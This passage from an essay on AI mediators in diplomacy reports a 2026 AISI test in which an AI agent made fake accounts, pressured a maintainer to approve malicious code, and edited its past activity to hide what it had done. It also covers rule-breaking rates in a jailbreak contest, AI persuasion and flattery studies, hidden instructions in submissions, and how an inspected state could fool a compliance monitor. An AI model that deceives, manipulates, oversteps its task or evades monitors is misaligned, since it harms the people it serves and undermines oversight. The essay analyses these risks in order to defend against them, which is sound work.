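The more such attempts a party can make, the more likely it is that at least one will work. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a public competition to make 22 AI agents break their rules, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Just over 60,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about one in thirty. At that rate, a party making 100 independent attempts would have a 97 percent chance of at least one success. In real talks it might get only one or two attempts, but it could practise beforehand on its own copy if the model's weights were public.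 These figures come from 2025 models, and newer ones probably break their rules less often.

Human intermediaries yield to influence for other reasons. In 2015 the United Nations envoy to Libya, Bernardino León, negotiated a well-paid job in the United Arab Emirates while he was mediating a conflict in which that country backed one side. The same year, newspapers published recordings in which the arbitrator Slovenia had appointed in its border dispute with Croatia discussed the tribunal's confidential deliberations with a Slovenian official. Croatia withdrew from the case and has never accepted the tribunal's decision.

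Some people use violence against mediators. In 1948 members of Lehi, a Jewish extremist group, murdered the United Nations mediator Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem. Others wear them down. Lakhdar Brahimi, who followed Kofi Annan as envoy to Syria, resigned in 2014 after two rounds of talks in Geneva achieved almost nothing.

Nobody can offer a model a job, threaten its life or exhaust it with all-night sessions, which gives it an advantage over a human mediator. But attempts to manipulate a model may be harder to detect. Bribing a person tends to leave a trail, and an envoy may refuse the bribe and tell the other side about it. A slanted submission to a model looks much like an honest one, because parties are expected to argue their case, and a model that ignores a hidden instruction may not mention it.

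The parties could require the mediator to report any such instruction to both of them. A separate program could also reduce each submission to a plain list of claims, which the submitting side would check before the mediator saw it. This would remove much of the slanted wording and many hidden instructions, but not the false claims.

### When the mediator steers the parties

Researchers have tested how well AI persuades people in much larger trials than any on mediation. In one of the earlier trials, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64 percent of the cases where they were not equally persuasive. Without those details, it had no clear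 advantage.

In a bigger set of experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to change the minds of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point to the effect on average. Telling it to supply facts and evidence did more, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

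A conversation with an AI model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A government worried about persuasion could therefore insist on written proposals, though it would lose the chance to explore ideas with the mediator.

The newest trials compare AI with skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited competitive debaters, including four world champions, and professional fundraisers who had each held thousands of conversations with the public. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. Some returned for a second trial after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

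| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The parties to a negotiation could impose the same limits on an AI mediator, but it would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater.

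The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That would be little help to a government that had already signed a treaty under the AI's influence.

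### Would officials with staff resist?

Neither of Hackenburg's trials tested government negotiators. The participants were members of the public with little at stake and nobody to consult. An official has instructions from a minister, colleagues who may disagree, and usually a night to consider a proposal.

Knowledge of the subject gives some protection against AI persuasion. In the 2026 trials, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable participants and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones. The difference is modest, but even a well-informed member of the public knows far less about an issue than a diplomat who has worked on it for ten years. A single conversation would probably move a briefed official much less than it moved the participants.

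Officials guard best against harmful clauses when they form their own views. Suppose a mediator has a 30 percent chance of persuading any one official to accept a harmful clause, and five officials must all agree. If they judge it independently, the chance that all five accept is about 0.2 percent. If all five rely on a briefing based on the mediator's summaries, the chance could be close to 30 percent.

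Even good staff can't check what a mediator says about the rival's resolve. A mediator would also talk to the same delegation for months, whereas the trials measured single short conversations.

### The July 2026 incident

The models in these trials had instructions to persuade. An AI mediator would have instructions to help the parties reach an agreement, but it might start manipulating people to get one. The clearest evidence that a model can behave like this comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

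AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off safeguards against hacking. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake accounts and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes its reply to a maintainer: "I don't think your warning is fair." When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

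The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within its limits, but the model also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed.

In a follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulation and added statements to the model's working notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the limits of its task. But even after 16 additions, it kept attacking in every sample. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still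 attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The model's answers to questions were therefore a poor guide to how it behaved during a task. A foreign ministry would learn little about how an AI mediator would behave by interviewing it about its principles. It would learn more by watching the system handle a long practice negotiation that was close to failing.

The model's reasoning was also biased in one direction. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it made many invalid arguments that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable, but no invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. Anthropic found similar bias in incidents from its own testing. A mediator with a strong push towards agreement might likewise read a vague assurance as a firm promise.

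Other models behaved this way too. In 100 simulated hacking scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and the later Claude models Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in less than 1 percent. However, the later Claude models more often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, and GPT-6 Astra usually concluded that the results it saw were fabricated, so none of these figures reliably predicts how the models would behave in real use.

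A hacking challenge is also very different from a negotiation, since it rewards finding a way round obstacles. A mediator without internet access could not create fake accounts, but it could still invent a deadline or exaggerate a threat. The incident is also relevant to the first kind of steering, because one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the messages and reused the accounts.

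### Using advice that may be hostile

A government that cannot rule out steering can still limit how far the mediator's advice moves it. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, work out the best way to do this. In their model, an adviser has useful information and reports it honestly with a known probability. Otherwise it may say anything, so the listener plans for the most damaging possibility and chooses whichever rule for using the advice gives the best average result in that case.

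The best rule provably uses a "trust region", a set of reports that the listener takes at face value. The listener treats a report outside the region as if it were the closest one inside it, where closeness depends on how bad a wrong decision would be.

Suppose a state must decide what share of its reserves to mobilise, and a mediator reports the chance that the rival will attack. Full mobilisation is best if an attack is coming, and none is best if it is not. The loss is 100 times the square of the gap between the share mobilised and the best share, so mobilising half gives a loss of 25 whether or not the rival attacks. Before the report, the state puts the chance of an attack at 50 percent, and an honest report is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100 percent. The state puts the chance that the mediator is honest at 80 percent.

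| How the state uses the reports | Average cost if a dishonest mediator does its worst |
|---|---|
| Ignores them | 25.0 |
| Believes all of them | 28.3 |
| Believes those between 33 and 67 percent, and treats the rest as 33 or 67 | 22.5 |

A state that believes everything a mediator reports is worse off than a state with no mediator, because a dishonest mediator can report certain peace just before an attack. If the state believes only reports within set limits, it does better than it would alone, whatever the mediator says. If the mediator had a 95 percent chance of being honest, the state could believe reports that put the chance of attack between 17 and 83 percent. At a 60 percent chance of honesty, the range would shrink to between 45 and 55 percent, and at 50 percent or below the state should ignore the mediator.

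That last cutoff applies to questions with two possible answers. When there are more, advice can be useful even from an adviser that is probably dishonest, because it has to spread its lies over more alternatives to hide the truth. With ten possible answers, a chance of honesty just above 10 percent is sometimes enough.

If the state can only accept or reject a proposal and has no information of its own, it should either follow all the advice or ignore all of it. When accepting every proposal would do more harm than good on average, the state should follow the advice only if the chance of honesty is above a threshold of the same form as Coleman's, L/(L + G). For example, if the state would gain 10 from half of all proposals and lose 30 from the other half, the threshold is 0.75.

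Governments treat human envoys similarly. Washington used the Swiss channel for routine messages but gave little weight to the surprisingly generous offer in the 2003 fax. Under Dworczak and Smolin's rule, Washington would have given the fax more weight and counted it as moderately good news. Dworczak and Smolin also suggest that extreme advice could trigger more tests or a human decision, much as a foreign ministry checks a surprising message through a second channel.

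This caution also weakens true warnings. In the example, the state would treat an honest report of a 95 percent chance of attack as only a 67 percent chance. It would still mobilise two-thirds of its reserves, whereas Argentina's President Galtieri entirely dismissed Haig's accurate warning about the British.

Real governments would find the rule harder to apply. They don't know how likely a mediator is to be honest. A persuasive mediator could also argue for an exception, so officials would need to set the limits before the talks and keep to them. The rule also doesn't protect secrets. In Dworczak and Smolin's model, the listener would never share its private information with the adviser, but a mediator needs some of that information to find a deal.

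### Proposing terms and judging compliance

When an AI mediator only proposes terms, its influence over the parties is probably a greater risk than one party's influence over it. If one government has slanted the mediator's draft, the other can still reject it, though it may accept a worse share than it could have won. Persuasion by the mediator undermines that protection because it works on the officials who decide whether to reject the draft. One precaution is to have people who have never talked to the mediator make that decision.

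A party's influence over the system matters more when the system judges compliance. The verdict can be very short, which leaves little room for persuasion. But the inspected state often supplies much of the evidence, year after year, and has a strong incentive to learn what the system misses.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a state is breaking an agreement, and an AI monitor catches 95 percent of violations and raises no false alarms. After a clean report, the chance of a violation is about 0.6 percent. If the state has learned to write its records so that the monitor catches only half of violations, the chance is about 5 percent, but the report looks the same. Satellite images and other evidence that the inspected state does not produce would make it harder to deceive the monitor this way.

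A system that drafted an agreement and then judged compliance would combine the two risks. If its training or instructions rewarded preserving the agreement, it might interpret doubtful evidence as compliance, much as Mythos 5 interpreted doubtful evidence as permission to attack. The parties could reduce that risk by having a different system, one that had no part in the drafting, judge compliance.

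## Trials that compare AI and human mediators

Several experiments have compared AI systems with people doing the same mediation work. These systems had to follow a discussion, whereas the computer mediator in Casella and colleagues' bargaining experiment received only a one-word report from each side. Most trials involved students or online workers, and they tested how well the systems mediated and whether people felt able to trust them.

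### How well the machines mediated

The earliest system did not use a language model. Zancanaro, Stock and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation*, paired 48 Jewish and 48 Arab students at the University of Haifa. Each pair made an illustrated story about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, working in their own languages with 157 ready-made phrases. Experts had rated each phrase by whether it raised or lowered tension. A program tracked these ratings and sent the students prewritten questions, first to bring both sides' views into the story and later to move it towards a resolution. For half the pairs, two doctoral students who had spent years guiding meetings between Israelis and Palestinians did this job instead.

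With either kind of mediator, students became less angry with the other side and more positive in their attitude to the conflict. Neither kind made them more willing to compromise, the change rival states would most need. The two doctoral students who acted as human mediators had also helped write the program's questions, so the trial partly compared two ways of delivering the same people's expertise.

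In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafts many possible joint statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and returns the winner of a simulated vote. In 75 British groups, the researchers compared the system's statements with those written by a group member, whom they had trained for the task and offered a bonus each time the group preferred that member's statement. The groups preferred the system's statement 56 percent of the time.

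Outside judges found the system's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones, but not significantly fairer as summaries. Groups that used the system moved closer together in their views, unlike groups that only read each other's opinions. But views converged similarly when the human's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than who runs it. The simulated vote would be much less useful between two states, because two voters tie whenever they disagree about which draft is best.

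Neither of these trials involved a dispute that the parties had to settle. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues used a quarrel between a buyer and an online seller. The buyer believes the seller sent the wrong basketball jersey, the seller refuses a refund, and each has posted a bad review of the other. GPT-4 read 1,782 recorded versions of the quarrel one exchange at a time and rated from 1 to 10 how badly each needed a mediator. Its ratings averaged 5.5 for quarrels that ended with someone walking away and 3.2 for those that ended in a deal, although it could not see the endings. The researchers then showed 106 people one intervention by the model and one by an untrained person, without saying which was which, and 71 preferred the model's.

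Hale and colleagues also collected 98 new disputes with untrained human mediators. In the half where the mediator's timing most closely matched when a model would have stepped in, 11 percent of disputes failed, compared with 29 percent in the other half. This is weak evidence for AI mediation, because in a calm dispute both the mediator and the model would tend to stay silent, and the parties would probably have settled anyway. None of the parties in either part of the study dealt with an AI mediator.

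*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reports a trial in which 164 Americans recruited online played the seller in a dispute and GPT-4o always played the buyer. GPT-5 mediated some disputes, another online worker mediated others, and the rest had no mediator.

| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
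| Ended with someone walking away | 47% | 58% | 54% |
| Mediator's interventions per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | – |
| Share of opportunities in which the mediator suggested a trade-off | 38% | 7% | – |

The AI mediator suggested far more trade-offs than human mediators did, such as a refund in exchange for a corrected review. When the two sides' priorities left plenty of room for such trades, their joint gains tended to be higher with the AI, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The negativity of sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 after the AI stepped in, but did not change significantly after a human did. Another language model scored the emotions, and its scores agreed moderately well with human ratings for anger but hardly at all for fear or sadness.

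The difference in how many disputes failed could easily be due to chance. The researchers would have needed about 340 disputes with each kind of mediator to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

The mediators also had an easier job than a diplomat would, because both the AI and the human mediators could see how much each side cared about each issue, which rival governments try hard to hide. The AI mediator and the AI buyer came from the same company, OpenAI, and may have worked together unusually well. Hale and Gratch acknowledge that the results might not carry over to disputes between two people.

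### Whether people knew

The sellers in that trial learned only afterwards which of the other participants were machines. In Haifa, the researchers were careful not to reveal whether the mediator was a person or a program, and 36 of the 48 students who had the program thought it was a person. Much of the evidence that people accept AI mediators therefore comes from people who may have thought the mediator was human, whereas rival governments would know it was an AI.

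People often respond differently when they know AI was involved. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews research in which people rated identical texts much higher when the texts were labeled as human-written. It also cites 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. A human mediator who is open about using AI, as practitioners recommend, might also lose some trust.

Some people may refuse to take part in AI mediation at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help to run it. They had not seen what such a system could produce, whereas participants in the British trials had used the Habermas Machine and, in its standard procedure, knew that an algorithm wrote the statements. Reluctance may fade with experience, or reluctant people may never have signed up for the trials. Between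 states, reluctance to join could stop mediation before it began.

The Haifa students gave the human mediators an average of 5.15 out of 6 for trustworthiness and the program 4.44, even though most of those who had the program thought it was a person. The label therefore does not explain the whole difference in trust. The students gave both kinds of mediator almost the same scores for fairness. Zancanaro and colleagues suggest that the human mediators' messages sounded more natural.

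### Reported trust and required trust

The best comparison with professional mediators comes from the June 2026 study *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*. In it, 38 students prepared for an imaginary dispute with two roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to an AI for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a professional. The AI had instructions not to mention that it was an AI unless someone asked. On a five-point scale, average trust in the mediator rose by almost the same amount in both groups, from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the human.

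The AI may have gained some of that trust by flattery. It affirmed what the student had said in 37 percent of its messages, about twice the professionals' rate. Students cared slightly more about the issues in dispute after talking to the AI, and less after talking to a professional. A mediator preparing someone for talks would want them to care less about each issue, because that makes it easier to give way.

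The researchers then told the AI to challenge vague answers and affirm less, and tested it with 22 more students. The share of affirming messages fell to 17 percent. Trust rose from 3.00 to 3.41, but with so few students the rise could be chance. The study is too small to show that flattery caused the difference, but it suggests that people may trust a mediator more when it serves them less well.

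Even an honest rating does not show whether someone trusts a mediator enough for a particular job. A score of 3.47 out of 5 measures a feeling, but a person should accept a mediator only if the probability that it will serve them faithfully is above Coleman's threshold, L/(L + G). Suppose a person thinks this probability is 80 percent. In a dispute over a jersey, they might gain $3 from good mediation and lose $1 from bad. The threshold is then 0.25, so they should accept the mediator. If the same person were a minister facing a threshold of 0.9, they could give the same answer on a questionnaire but should refuse. The students with imaginary roommates had nothing to lose, so the task required almost no trust from them.

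An average rating also doesn't show whether each side's own threshold is met. If one government rated the AI 5 and the other rated it 2, the average would be 3.5, about what the AI scored with the students, but the second government might well refuse to begin.

In *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, a letter responding to the Habermas Machine study, Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) argue that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood its designers' choices, such as how to rank the statements and tune the model. A foreign ministry would look into those choices before it agreed to anything, and its trust might go down or up.

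### A mediator with nothing at stake

*Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (Cheng, Chung and colleagues, August 2026) describes a study in which 12 students in Taiwan explained why they might or might not listen to an AI mediator. The students worked in teams of three. Each team had 15 minutes to divide ten points among parts of an imaginary product pitch, and the researchers had given each member different priorities. When an AI system called Spritz detected friction in the group chat, it privately asked the members for their reasons and posted an anonymous summary.

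The students knew Spritz was an AI and saw it as neutral because it had no stake in the result. One thought people would give way more easily to an AI's request than to a teammate's. But the lack of a stake became a weakness when the students discussed whether a future system should also advise or challenge them. One said deadlocked members could dismiss an AI's judgement by saying it didn't understand the situation. Another said an AI could not take responsibility for what it said, so the team should not treat it as a member.

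The study had no human mediators for comparison, and the students were partly commenting on systems they had only imagined. Still, their reasoning would apply to governments. Governments might accept an AI mediator while it relays and summarises, but give little weight to its assessment that their demands are unrealistic. It would probably need the kind of outside backing that Kofi Annan had in Kenya.

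*AI Mediation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, describes how the mediator Myer Sankary used ChatGPT in a real dispute over a broken lease. The landlord wanted $550,000, and the guarantor of the lease would pay no more than $120,000. Sankary asked ChatGPT what figure to propose, and it suggested $275,000. Without revealing the number, he got both sides to agree to accept it if they couldn't settle on one themselves. They then went back to bargaining and settled at $270,000.

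The Program on Negotiation attributes the deal to the parties' wish not to leave the outcome to ChatGPT. That is plausible, but people also settle to avoid a ruling from a judge or human arbitrator, so a sealed figure from an experienced lawyer might have worked just as well. The parties did trust ChatGPT in Coleman's sense, since they agreed to be bound by a number they hadn't seen. But they also relied on Sankary, who had seen the number and could have withheld it if it had been absurd.

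### What the trials left out

No party in these trials had an intelligence service, risked losing a war, or had a serious motive to tamper with the mediator. The sellers could earn at most an extra $3. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Habermas Machine study, acknowledges that the system assumes people state their opinions sincerely. People who used it repeatedly might learn how to manipulate the result. The paper also leaves open whether participants would act in good faith if the political stakes were real, and whether trust in the system could survive a political fight. It says states could use AI mediation to negotiate a shared text, but calls this speculative and suggests that existing methods might still handle the details of higher-stakes agreements.

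None of the researchers planted a bias in a mediator to see whether the parties would notice. Like IFIT's scores for conflict advice, the results therefore measure competence and provide almost no evidence about loyalty. Most of the human mediators were also beginners, so the results don't show whether an AI that suggests more trade-offs than an online worker on a $3.50 base payment would also suggest more than a United Nations envoy.

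The trials could also understate what AI can now do. The Habermas Machine ran on a model from 2022, the roommate study used GPT-4o, and the newest model in any trial was GPT-5, from August 2025. Current models would probably draft better statements and find more trades. The lack of evidence on loyalty would matter no less, though, because a stronger model could also hide a bias more skilfully.

### A trial that would come closer

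A more realistic trial would give the parties real money to lose and a mediator that might betray them. Teams of three professional negotiators could bargain over a shared river, with each team given a secret minimum share. The mediator would be either an experienced human or an AI, and the teams would know which. In half the negotiations, the organisers would pay the human or train the AI further to favour one side. The teams would know the odds but not which mediators were biased.

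Each team would have a day to check the mediator. Teams could run test disputes on copies of the AI, or interview the human mediator and people who had worked with them. They could also try to influence the mediator, for example with hidden instructions or an offer of money, and would win a prize if the other side didn't notice. This would give them a small version of the motives and resources that governments have.

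The organisers could also measure required trust directly. Suppose a team gains $200 if the mediator turns out to be honest. Before the talks, it says which of these losses it would risk if the mediator turns out to be biased:

| Possible loss | Chance of an honest mediator that makes the risk worthwhile |
|---|---|
| $50 | Above 20% |
| $200 | Above 50% |
| $800 | Above 80% |
| $1,800 | Above 90% |

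The organisers would then pick one of the losses at random and hold the team to its answer, so the team would have reason to answer truthfully. A team that accepted the $200 risk and refused the $800 one would be estimating the chance of honesty at between 50 and 80 percent, assuming it was indifferent to risk. The organisers would have to provide the money at the start, since few people would risk $1,800 of their own.

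If the teams answered both before and after their day of checks, the change in their answers would show how much assurance the checks gave them. If they also filled in an ordinary trust questionnaire, researchers could see how a score of 3.5 out of 5 relates to what people will risk.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose teams notice a biased human mediator half the time and a biased AI mediator 70 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the organisers would need about 90 biased mediators of each kind. They would also need the same number of honest ones, making 360 negotiations in all. Sixty teams could provide these by taking part in 12 each, though repeated results from the same team would count for somewhat less than results from new teams.

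Money would still be a poor substitute for the risk of war. Two friendly governments could run a somewhat more realistic trial using a minor dispute of their own, such as one over fishing quotas. A human would mediate as usual, while an AI worked from the same papers and produced a sealed proposal. The governments would open it only after signing their own agreement, and each would privately record whether it would have preferred the AI's proposal. They would risk little except a leak of the papers, which they could guard against by running the AI on a machine they controlled jointly.
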